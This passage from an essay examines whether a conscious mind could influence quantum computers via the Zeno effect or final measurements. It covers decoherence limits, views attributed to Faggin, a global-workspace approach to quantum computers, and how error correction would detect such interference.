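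A quantum computer calculates with qubits that its designers isolate from their surroundings, so Stapp's mechanism would not face the rapid decoherence that it faces in a neuron. Physicists have already measured the Zeno effect in superconducting qubits.

Suppose an operation flips a qubit in 50 nanoseconds. To have a 90% chance of keeping the qubit in its starting state throughout, a mind would need to measure it about 24 times, or once every 2 nanoseconds. That is about half a billion measurements a second, compared with the 10¹⁹ or more that a neuron would require on Tegmark's figures.

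Such measurements would be easy to notice, because each one destroys interference. If a mind measured a qubit at random moments, γ times a second on average, the qubit's coherence would fall as exp(−γt). Good superconducting qubits stay coherent for 100 microseconds or more, so γ can be at most about 10,000 a second, even if the mind's measurements cause all of the coherence loss. That rate is about 50,000 times too slow to stop the flip. A mind that acted only occasionally could stay within this limit, but its interventions would show up as failed operations.

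A mind might instead select the result when the computer measures its qubits at the end. Kleiner and Ludwig allow that if consciousness is connected with measurement, as in Chalmers and McQueen's theory, checks on a quantum computer might leave room for it. But programmers design quantum algorithms to make the right answer likely. If that answer has a probability of 99%, a mind could change the result only by making it wrong. It would have more freedom in a calculation meant to produce random numbers, as it would if it acted on a photon generator.

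Faggin's statements about quantum computers are hard to reconcile. According to Closer To Truth's *Faggin's Quantum Information-Based Panpsychism*, he predicts that no machine can ever have quantum consciousness. In the Thought Economics interview, he says that a fleeting consciousness accompanies a quantum computation while the state stays pure, but that the computer lacks free will because engineers control every variable. The engineers do not control the results of the final measurements, though, and in the 2020 theory free will consists of those results. Faggin also says a machine would become conscious if a quantum field could control it directly.

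*What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer* (2026) applies the global workspace theory to quantum computers. In the classical version of that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain copies it to many areas, but nothing can copy an unknown quantum state. The paper therefore explains conscious access through correlations between parts of the computer, and accepts that we cannot learn from this what the computer's experience would be like. The proposal concerns whether a quantum computer could have experiences, and would not let those experiences affect the result.

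A mind would probably have less opportunity to influence future quantum computers during a calculation. To correct errors, these computers will spread each unit of information over many qubits and repeatedly check whether those qubits still agree. The checks will detect a disturbance to a few qubits and allow the computer to undo it, whether a photon or a mind caused it.
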